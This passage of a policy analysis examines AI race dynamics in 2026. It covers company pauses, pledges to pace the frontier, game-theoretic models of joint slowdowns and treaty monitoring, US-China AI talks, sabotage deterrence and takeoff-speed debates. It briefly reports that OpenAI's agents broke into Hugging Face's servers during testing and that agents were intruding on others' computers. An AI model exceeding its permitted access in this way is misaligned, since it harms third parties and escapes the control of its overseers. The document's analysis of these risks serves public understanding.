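Outsiders can't easily check that the delay is real. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic kept launching products in the meantime, including Fable 5.2 ten days before it sold shares to the public. The best evidence for the delay is Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October, in which the company said it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches, which is sceptical,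 believes that Anthropic postponed something.

This weakens the strong version of the pessimists' claim, that a leader with close rivals won't slow down at all. OpenAI stopped valuable work twice, and Anthropic stopped without an incident forcing it to. The record fits much better with a milder version, in which leaders give up a few weeks for safety but not most of their lead. Nobody has yet stopped all capability research for even two months. Stopping to fix a problem is also poor evidence of restraint, since a company whose agents are breaking into other people's computers has legal and commercial reasons to stop them whether or not it has a lead.

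### What each company asked of the others

In the summer of 2026, employees of the main AI companies and many other researchers signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, and by late September it had more than 1,300 signatures. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz explains that the signatories wanted the ability to set the pace later, unlike those calling for a pause, who wanted development to stop now. Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed, said the slowdown he had in mind was temporary and would still leave progress much faster than it was at the time.

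Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Of these, Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the idea. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace.

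The companies gave up little by endorsing a slower pace, because the proposals depended on everyone taking part. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, noted that any of the companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition, the pursuit of profit and Trump's opposition all stood in the way of a joint slowdown.

In mid-September Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. He thinks each company can decide for itself whether to slow down, without requiring its rivals to do the same. But Meta was not leading at the time, so its delay doesn't test the pessimists' claim.

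OpenAI made neither of its pauses conditional on what competitors did. For longer pauses, it wants common standards so that a company that takes more time over safety is not at a disadvantage. In an essay published a few hours after Amodei's in November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers could raise the limit in steps as their safeguards improved. Altman and Brockman did not say what should happen to a company that exceeded it.

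Anthropic's November delay had no condition attached either, despite its February policy. But Amodei wrote that pausing AI development altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees on behalf of the AI Futures Project. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause at once to gain time and show China that the United States was serious about a deal.

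Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It is their most formal joint commitment and covers four layers of safety controls and audits. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI, according to Gan (2026) in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Signing did not oblige the companies to slow down, so none of them needed to make its signature conditional on China. Three days earlier, Trump had told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot.

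### When can two rivals both hold back?

The policy writer Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says American AI companies feel trapped in a prisoner's dilemma with one another and, to a lesser extent, with China. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replies that this description is wrong because the situation is now so dangerous that a company should stop even if it has to do so alone.

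Either man could be right, depending on the danger, in a model by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh. In their paper *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies each choose a speed between 0, a complete pause, and 1, full speed. A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research or in society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed, g, that is less than 1. While the more capable company's AI is above the threshold, a disaster may happen at any moment and end both companies' profits for good.

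Each company's profit grows with its own capability, at rate α, and shrinks as its rival advances, at the smaller rate β. If both race, their profits grow at α − β a year. If both start at the threshold and advance only as fast as it rises, their profits grow at g(α − β). Take the simplest case, in which racing brings a constant risk of disaster, λ, and future profits lose value at a rate r. For each dollar of current annual profit, the two futures are worth

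pacing = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth more when

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth the companies give up by slowing down. Suppose racing makes their profits grow by 10 percent a year and safety advances at half of full speed. They then gain from slowing down together only if racing carries a risk of disaster above about 5 percent a year. If safety advances at 80 percent of full speed, they give up less growth by slowing down, and the threshold falls to 2 percent.

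Most people would want AI companies to slow down well before the risk reached 5 percent a year. The companies in the model wait because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that also cared about harm to others would find it easier to hold back.

Each company must also resist breaking away. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a company that falls behind races until it catches up, and one that is ahead goes at most a chosen distance above the threshold, then waits. A company that breaks away therefore gains only a short advantage, after which both face a more dangerous world.

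Whether this is enough depends on the risk. When the risk is low, the companies race. When it is high, pacing is a stable outcome and racing is not. In between, both are stable, so a company will race if it expects its rival to race and may hold back if it expects restraint. Public declarations like those of September could matter in that middle range, even without penalties, if they changed what each company expected of the others.

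A leader's pause also does more to limit the danger than a follower's. The danger in the model depends on the most capable AI in existence, so it keeps growing as before if only the follower stops. If the leader stops, the most capable AI stops improving until the follower catches up. When the danger is high enough, the leader gains from stopping even if the follower continues. This supports Irving, but it doesn't show that the danger in 2026 was that high.

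Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh consider companies that see a rival's new capability only when the rival deploys the model. Suppose companies deploy each capability four months after developing it, and two of them have agreed to advance at half speed. If one secretly advances at full speed, it will gain a lead equal to two months of full-speed work before the other notices. A longer delay allows a larger lead, which makes cheating more tempting.

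When Anthropic kept Mythos from the public for months, it reduced the danger of misuse but also made it harder for rivals to tell how far ahead Anthropic was. Outside evaluators working inside each company could help rivals judge the gap, if rivals trusted them to report what they saw.

In this part of the model, hidden systems are harmless until a company deploys them, but in 2026 several of the worst incidents happened during internal training and testing. If companies believe that developing a system in secret can hurt them straight away, they have less reason to cheat than in the model, though any cheating puts outsiders in more danger.

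Gan has adapted his takeoff model to three competing companies and compared a race with a common limit on the share of computing power each spends on capability research. When the companies race, they cross his capability scale in the usual 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, again an illustrative figure. Under the limit that is best for the three together, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and most of the benefit is lost.

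In Gan's model, companies race because each fears losing the market to the others. When they are racing at full speed, another month of delay would reduce the danger by about eleven times as much as a company would need to justify waiting if there were no market to lose. But Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies would race this fast, so the model can't show that fear of losing the market drives real companies.

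The model also gives a reason to doubt that the White House accord will slow anyone down. Auditors may get companies to take more precautions, but each company still gains as much as before from going faster. In the model, if every company raised the share of its computing power spent on safety research from the usual 5 percent to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe in a race would fall only from 75 to 54 percent.

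AI companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might break competition law, because such an agreement can look like a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether an agreement would be legal, according to UA.News. Amodei wants Congress to set the limits instead. He proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors, and Anthropic has voluntarily begun a 14-day version. Such a law could stop American companies from overtaking one another during a slowdown, but Amodei estimates that Chinese developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind.

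## Have the United States and China coordinated?

American companies could slow down for much longer if Chinese developers slowed down too, but that would probably take an agreement between the two governments. By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. American officials also said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Neither government had agreed to limit what its developers may build or how quickly they may build it.

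### First contacts, 2024 and 2025

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. American officials complained about China's misuse of AI, Chinese officials complained about American technology restrictions, and the delegations issued no joint statement.

That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The promise probably required little change from either government, since neither had announced a plan to hand that decision to a machine.

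At the Paris summit in February 2025, where Vance attacked "excessive regulation", the United States refused to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that China and dozens of other countries signed. The declaration put no limits on AI development, so the refusal is little evidence of whether the United States would accept a limit that also bound China.

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global AI body that July, and it became the World AI Cooperation Organization a year later. The organization may increase China's influence, but its promise to help developing countries obtain AI does nothing to slow Chinese developers.

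### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The first two meetings produced a framework for tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and a promise to improve communication about AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In Washington, Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of the technology, according to China's official summary of the talks, cited in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). This suggests that officials had begun discussing AI before September.

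The Washington summit produced the most specific commitments. The White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, which would next meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

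On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that Americans should have "no illusions" about their differences with China.

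Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington restricted the renting of advanced chips to Chinese companies and two days after Beijing threatened countermeasures. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, and he called this one of the trip's main achievements (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but he did not say what they would cover or when the two governments would negotiate them (*Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results*, WGCU, 2026).

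As of early December, the two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Trade may take up much of their time, because the two countries' tariff truce expires on 10 January.

### Where the two accounts differ

According to the White House, both governments agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, but Chinese officials still used "AI" in their account of the Shenzhen meeting. The American name makes the dialogue sound more ambitious than it is, since neither government has said the talks concern whether to build AI far beyond human ability.

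The military understanding is vaguer. Bessent described it in two ways in the same interview, first as human involvement in "any military decisions" and then as a rule for major operations. Under the second version, a commander could approve a whole campaign and let AI systems choose every target. China's foreign ministry mentioned no military limits in its account, as Centrum.cz points out. The state news agency Xinhua quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi has not publicly committed China to Bessent's version, though he may well accept it. By late November neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

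Even the incident channel looks less settled than it did in September. Bessent said in November that the two sides had agreed to establish it. Nine days later The Straits Times reported that they had agreed "in principle to explore" such a mechanism, and that it was still unclear what it would cover or how it would work. Officials would have to decide which events to report, how soon, and how much to reveal about the system involved. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows why the channel matters. If agents in an American test broke into a Chinese company's servers, Beijing could easily mistake the accident for an attack by the US government.

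Trump's promise of guardrails seems to conflict with his speech in Shenzhen the day before. According to Interfax-Ukraine, he rejected "globalist" regulation and anything else that could control or restrain the technology. A deal between two countries isn't global regulation, but his broader rejection would rule out any guardrail strong enough to slow an American company.

China has not offered to slow down either. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi called for cooperation on safety while in Shenzhen. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that he had earlier urged safeguards in Washington, while Trump resisted curbs. But safeguards would not necessarily slow AI development. Beijing objected to Amodei's September proposal mainly because it included limits on chips. Beijing has never said publicly whether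 it would accept a slowdown without those limits, and Washington does not seem to have asked.

### How much coordination is that?

Cooperation can range from conversation to a joint slowdown. The table lists five steps, roughly ordered by how much each would constrain the two countries.

| Step | What it would take | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Talking | Regular meetings about AI risks | Reached, though mostly between leaders and senior officials |
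| Warning each other | A working channel and rules on what to report | Agreed in outline |
| Shared testing | Exchanging methods, then testing models together | American officials expect an exchange of methods |
| Verified limits | Caps on training or capability that each side can check | None |
| Joint slowdown | Both countries' developers advancing more slowly than they could | None |

The two countries have reached the first step and part of the second. That is progress since Geneva, where they couldn't produce a joint statement. But nothing they have agreed so far contradicts the pessimists' prediction that rivals would not agree to slow down together. The military understanding limits only how armed forces use AI, so a company could train a dangerous model without breaking it.

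Exchanging test methods could be the most useful of the new commitments, because a limit on what models may do can't work unless both countries measure ability in the same way. The exchange could also be fairly safe for both, since describing how to test a model for hacking skills doesn't require handing over the model. But Bessent said he expected the exchange to happen, and reports of the Shenzhen summit mention no session where experts shared their methods.

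Progress on trade suggests that such promises are slow to take effect. The Board of Trade, which the two countries set up after the May summit, held its first meeting on 13 November, according to China's commerce ministry. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that a key measure of success would be whether the leaders' agreements became working arrangements. The White House announced the AI dialogue in late September, so it is early to call it a failure by that standard.

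The friendliness of the summits may also depend on Trump and Xi personally. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump has about two years left in office, and a pause in AI development would have to continue after he leaves.

### What a pause agreement would need

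Plan A, a 2026 scenario by Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, describes such a pause (summarised by Gan). In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. Their developers continue until AI matches top human experts in 2035, then pause until 2040. MIRI wants a halt much sooner, because it doubts that anyone could safely build AI as capable as Plan A allows.

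During the pause, each country would declare its computing power. Inspectors would count the chips to find any that a government had not declared, and audit the data centres to catch forbidden training on the declared chips. Developers could train models only in audited clusters, and research would be open to scrutiny. Counting would be hard in China, where some chips may have been smuggled in and Huawei makes more every year. The United States would have to let inspectors examine the data centres of companies such as OpenAI, whose secrets it is trying to keep from China. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security.

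In Gan's model, an agreement by both countries to pause for twelve months leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, barely below the 29 percent when the leader pauses alone. The agreement adds little in the first year because the follower could not have overtaken the leader by then anyway. Its main advantage is that it allows a longer pause, which lowers the chance to 7 percent after 24 months and 2.3 percent after 36. But if the follower completes its own takeoff after the leader does, the 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe.

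### Why the time to catch a cheat shrinks

An agreement like Plan A has to make secret development unattractive. Gan models this as a game in which each government either pauses or advances. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both advance. If one advances secretly while the other pauses, it gets 3.2 and its rival gets 0.6. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both advance.

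The payoffs come from values that Gan chose for illustration. Surviving is worth 1 to each country. Controlling the outcome is worth another 4, which they share equally unless one gets ahead unopposed. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause and 40 percent if both race. After the costs of pausing (0.2) or developing (0.8), this gives

both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

both race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0

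Now add inspectors who discover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month. The leader has w months to respond before the follower overtakes it. The chance that inspectors find the programme in time is

1 − e^(−mw)

If they do, the leader resumes development and both countries get the racing payoff of 1.0. If they don't, the cheat gets 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile when this gamble is worth no more than the 2.5 from complying, which requires

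m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / w = 0.383 / w

So if the leader has half as long to respond, the two countries need twice as much monitoring.

The United States and China would also accept only a limited amount of monitoring. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, and monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 times m, the monthly rate at which inspectors detect a secret programme. The most they would accept is therefore m = 1.5/27, or 0.056. At that rate, inspectors would take 18 months on average to discover a secret programme, which is enough to deter cheating only if the leader has at least 6.9 months to respond.

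When the pause begins, the follower would need twelve months to catch up with the leader. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and in the model their computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later catches up sooner. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after a year of pausing and to 5.7 months after two years, even though neither country's best AI model has changed. It drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9, after which the burden of the monitoring needed to prevent cheating exceeds the agreement's value to either side.

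Changes to the assumptions move that date a long way.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart its research | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research during the pause | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
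| The follower gets 41 percent of its initial progress from the leader, not 81 percent | 2.5 |
| The follower has as many chips as the leader and copies nothing | Never |

With cheaper monitoring, the agreement in the example effectively lasts for the whole 36-month pause, because a rival that starts cheating after month 31.8 could not overtake the leader before the leader is due to restart. Research into cheaper chip monitoring could therefore matter as much to a treaty as goodwill between presidents.

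The last two rows of the table complicate Goldstein and Salib's case for a truce between evenly matched rivals. In Gan's model, closely matched countries find it harder to keep such a deal because each has less time to react if the other cheats. If Chinese developers are becoming less dependent on American discoveries, an agreement made now would be easier to enforce than the same agreement made later.

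Gan's result also supports part of Yudkowsky's 2022 argument that restraint by the leading powers would only delay disaster unless hardware and software also stopped improving. In Gan's model, the means of breaking a joint pause accumulate while it lasts. A cap on new chips would keep the leader's response time from shrinking. Without a cap, the five-year pause in Plan A looks very hard to police, because computing power that doubled every six months would grow about a thousandfold in that time. Plan A also pauses at a higher level of AI capability than Gan's example, and more capable AI would probably speed up secret research.

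### How far to trust the model

Nobody knows how much either government values control over the future, and Gan says that no evidence guided the value he chose, so the 18.9 months are not a forecast of how long a real treaty would last. His monitoring cost also leaves out the risk that inspectors would steal secrets. Even when the agreement can hold, both countries may still race, because each will race if it expects the other to.

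The model also sets a low standard for monitoring. At the start of the pause, inspectors need only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time, which is enough to deter cheating. A government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring, more than three times what the two countries would be willing to pay for. Governments that feared for their survival might insist on the higher standard.

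The agreement is harder to sustain when Gan replaces the mild risks in the game with those from his takeoff model, where racing brings an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather fall behind than resume the race, so its threat to restart isn't believable and no amount of monitoring deters the follower from cheating. Six months of safety research make racing safe enough for the threat to work again, and the agreement can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. So a government that fully accepted the pessimists' view of the danger could not convincingly threaten to answer cheating by racing. MIRI would reply that a rival that also understood the danger would not want to cheat.

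### Threatening sabotage instead

Some writers think rivals could restrain each other by force without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

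Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state trying to dominate the world with AI endangers its rivals. If it loses control of its system, everyone is at risk, and if it keeps control, it can threaten the survival of every other state. The rivals therefore have good reason to stop the project early. They could secretly corrupt its training runs, attack its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. A government that expects this response should not seek dominance. The researchers think such attacks are easy enough that the great powers are already in this position.

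Sabotage would make a leader's threat to punish cheating believable, because the leader could carry it out without resuming dangerous research itself. It would also let a country that was behind restrain one that was ahead, so China could in principle stop an American bid for superintelligence without matching it.

The main objection is that nobody knows when to strike. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in many small steps inside buildings that outsiders can't enter. A state might wait for proof and act too late, or act on a suspicion and start a war over an ordinary product. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise much of this, and list defining the thresholds for escalation and watching rival projects among the problems with no purely technical solution. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend agreed steps of escalation, data centres far from cities, and enough transparency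 for each side to see what the other is building.

That transparency is much of what a treaty would require, so the threat of sabotage doesn't avoid the hardest part of making an agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in a 2025 paper that Gan cites, also note that advances in technology can make deterrence temporary. A country could bury its data centres or spread them out, or better algorithms might let it train a dangerous model on a cluster too small for its rival to notice. The threat is aimed at bids for dominance, so ordinary competition could continue at full speed below whatever level provoked an attack. If each side guessed that level differently, a company might cross it without knowing.

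## Does a narrow lead favour the pessimists' theory over its rivals?

China's best models have stayed within a year of America's, and neither government has agreed to anything that would slow its developers down. The pessimists expected both, but so did many people who think AI will probably go well. An event supports one theory over another only if the other theory made it less likely, so these two facts don't show which group is right.

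### What each camp expected

Yudkowsky was arguing about leads long before *AGI Ruin*. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records that he debated the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and again live in June 2011. "Foom" was their name for a sudden jump in ability by an AI that improves itself. Yudkowsky expected the jump to be local as well as fast. One project's AI would become good at redesigning itself, and within weeks or even hours it would be so far ahead of everything else in the world that the second-best project would hardly matter.

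Hanson expected AI to improve through many small advances, spread across many projects that borrowed from one another. A project that moved ahead would soon have imitators, so none could leave the rest far behind.

The period since R1 looks more like Hanson's picture. DeepSeek built on other groups' research and published its own, and distillation is also a form of borrowing, even if the original model's developer objects. Hanson was less right about where AI would get its knowledge. He admired Cyc, a project to enter common sense into a computer by hand, whereas today's models learn mostly from huge amounts of text. Yudkowsky can also reply that the jump he predicted hasn't happened yet, and that his argument doesn't require the leading projects to be far apart before it does.

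The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for a slow takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first, and that it will already have almost as large an effect as AGI itself. By "slow" he means that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore take growth of 19 percent a year, about six times the usual rate.

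Close competition follows fairly naturally from Christiano's argument, because if a slightly worse system nearly always exists, a rival may well own it. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a slow takeoff as one in which ordinary political and economic competition matters more than any single actor, apart from a few giants such as the American and Chinese governments. According to the wiki table *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, Yudkowsky thinks a single project could get massively ahead, but Christiano disagrees.

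In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay passage by passage and then argued with him. He accepted that a weaker system would nearly always come first but doubted that it would matter much. He pointed out that the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction had a predecessor that almost did about an hour earlier, and that chimpanzees share most of the human brain design but don't get a tenth of the way to the Moon. He expected the economy to grow at roughly its normal rate until AI abruptly killed everyone. He also expected that if the people who first saw signs of danger held back, somebody else would carry on and destroy the world.

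The narrow lead in 2026 fits a slow takeoff at least as well as a fast one, because Christiano's view more or less predicts close rivals, while Yudkowsky's only allows for them.

### What the evidence touches

To argue that a lead is too short to rely on, the pessimists need only claim that making AI safe takes longer than the lead lasts, that rivals won't stop, and that an unsafe system would be a disaster for everyone, whoever built it. None of these claims requires a fast takeoff. A researcher might agree with Christiano, expect takeoff to last five years, and think alignment will take ten. If the nearest rival is seven months behind and won't stop, she should conclude, as MIRI does, that the leader can't make AI safe by slowing down unilaterally.

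A slow takeoff would help her in one way, because governments would see alarming systems before deadly ones and might act. But it would make Yudkowsky's pivotal act harder. A developer only slightly ahead of several others probably can't force them all to stop, so it would lose what he saw in 2022 as the way out of the race.

The record since 2024 provides direct evidence about how long leads last and some evidence about whether rivals will hold back. It provides very little evidence about how long alignment will take or whether failure would kill everyone, and MIRI's estimate of a 90 percent chance of extinction depends heavily on those two judgments. Someone who thinks alignment will take a few months can accept every measured lag and still be an optimist.

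### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much evidence should change someone's mind. You multiply the probability you gave each theory beforehand by how probable the event would be if that theory were true, then scale the results so that they add up to 100 percent.

This section compares three simplified theories. In the pessimists' theory, takeoff is fast, alignment takes longer than any lead lasts, and rivals won't stop. In "gradual competition", takeoff is slow, rivals stay close, and there is enough time to make AI safe. In "durable lead", one country stays years ahead, as some experts in 2022 thought the United States already was. The event used to compare them is that the best followers stayed within a year of the frontier from 2024 to 2026. All the probabilities are invented.

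| | Pessimists' theory | Gradual competition | Durable lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Chance it gave to rivals staying within a year | 70% | 85% | 15% |
| The two multiplied | 0.210 | 0.340 | 0.045 |
| Probability afterwards | 35% | 57% | 8% |

The pessimists' theory gains five points, so a pessimist could truthfully say that the evidence made it more likely. But gradual competition, its main rival, gains seventeen, so the pessimists' theory is further behind than before. Both gain at the expense of the durable lead. Someone who thinks close rivals were equally likely under both theories should leave the ratio of the two theories' probabilities unchanged.

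Suppose the pessimists' theory implied a 95 percent chance that the US and Chinese governments would not agree on any binding limits by December 2026, and each rival theory implied an 85 percent chance. If they don't agree, the probability of the pessimists' theory rises only from 35 to 38 percent, because all the theories made that outcome likely.

The developers' pauses of 2026 stopped training for only a few weeks, but they could matter more than two years of close competition, depending on how a reader interprets them. Suppose the pauses had a 50 percent chance of happening under both rival theories. A reader who thinks they had a 25 percent chance under the pessimists' theory should lower that theory's probability from 38 to 23 percent, below its starting point. Another reader, who regards most of the pauses as repairs that any company would have had to make, might put that chance at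 45 percent and should then lower the theory's probability only to 35 percent.

The calculation assumes that the three events are independent under each theory. They aren't quite, because a developer with a close rival is less likely to pause. Better numbers wouldn't solve the basic problem that optimists and pessimists made many of the same predictions about this period.

### Did talk of a race create the race?

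Some scholars offer an explanation that has little to do with takeoff, which is that people may talk themselves into a race that nobody was forced to run. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that the race narrative alone, like an actual race, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. They looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

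Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, went further in a later essay, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing America to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He worries that the story could become self-fulfilling. If American companies and officials say that China is racing, Washington may respond by dropping safety rules and trying to hold China back. Officials in Beijing may then decide that caution is too risky for them too and start racing, which would make the original warnings seem correct.

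There is some evidence for the early steps. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Mateusz recounts that when the USCC recommended an American Manhattan Project in 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that it cited no evidence that China's government wanted AGI in order to gain a decisive advantage.

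The White House published its AI Action Plan around the time of the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to an anecdote in Transformer, a Chinese participant at the conference said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

The last step, a push for AGI by the Chinese state, seems to be missing. If talk of a race does make governments race, it has so far done so mainly in Washington. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and the five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways to develop general AI. As of spring 2026, the government had made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which Transformer considers necessary for a serious state-led attempt at AGI.

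Race talk also does little to explain why the lead is narrow. Chinese developers caught up through good engineering, published research and some copying, and most of them wanted customers. They would probably have done much the same if American politicians had never talked about a race. Ó hÉigeartaigh's theory is better at explaining why governments didn't use the remaining lead to slow down.

China does have ambitions in AI. A Transformer article traces American fears to 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. But wanting to lead an industry is different from racing to superintelligence. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make the same distinction about the United States in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), where they argue that the country could keep a general technological advantage over China without such a race. The Transformer article isn't independent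 support for Ó hÉigeartaigh, since its author wrote a paper with him on the subject.

Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that a government can't easily tell whether a rival's AI is for civilian or military use. It may therefore see a data centre built for office workers as a threat and respond by building more of its own. This explanation doesn't depend on anyone exaggerating, and it would suit the pessimists better because changing the rhetoric wouldn't remove the uncertainty.

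*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic of the race story who says that the actual race to AGI is mostly among American companies. This criticism leaves much of the pessimists' case intact. In 2022 Yudkowsky was worried about Facebook AI Research, and he would have had the same worry if China had no AI industry.

### Forced or chosen?

MIRI argues that a government that understood the danger would have no reason to race. On this account, governments are racing partly because they are mistaken, and persuasion could stop them. The race would then be partly chosen, though people often take the pessimists to believe that it is forced, meaning that anyone who holds back loses, whatever their views.

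The most direct test is how rivals respond when a developer slows down. Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model until January 2027. If OpenAI and the Chinese developers speed up, win its customers and push it to abandon the delay, it will look as if competition forces developers to race. If they match the delay, or if Anthropic loses little by it, developers had more freedom to slow down than the pessimists thought.

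Policy changes that happen while the gap stays the same are also useful evidence. One example is Trump's softer line on guardrails after the November 2026 elections. A president responding only to the size of the American lead would have had no reason to change his position.

The order of events may eventually be evidence too. Mateusz notes that people who favour racing commonly claim China would race whatever America did. They would be right if Beijing turned out to have secretly begun a superintelligence project before any American one. If Beijing started only after Washington did, and its officials gave the American project as their reason, Ó hÉigeartaigh would have the better explanation.

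In January 2025 Axios reporters wrote that Biden's senior staff had told them, in every background conversation, that the aim was to keep China from winning in AI. Since the officials said this in private as well as in public, they seem to have been sincere. That makes it harder to dismiss their policy as a sales pitch, though they could still have been wrong about China.

On this limited evidence, governments had more choice than companies. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause and made its new policy depend on how far ahead of its competitors it was. Washington said it was racing China but loosened its controls on chip sales there, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the American government hasn't consistently been racing. They also see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had already written in *Against racing to AGI* (2025)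 that they did not think a race to AGI was under way, although the rhetoric was moving in that direction.

### How *AI 2027* has done so far

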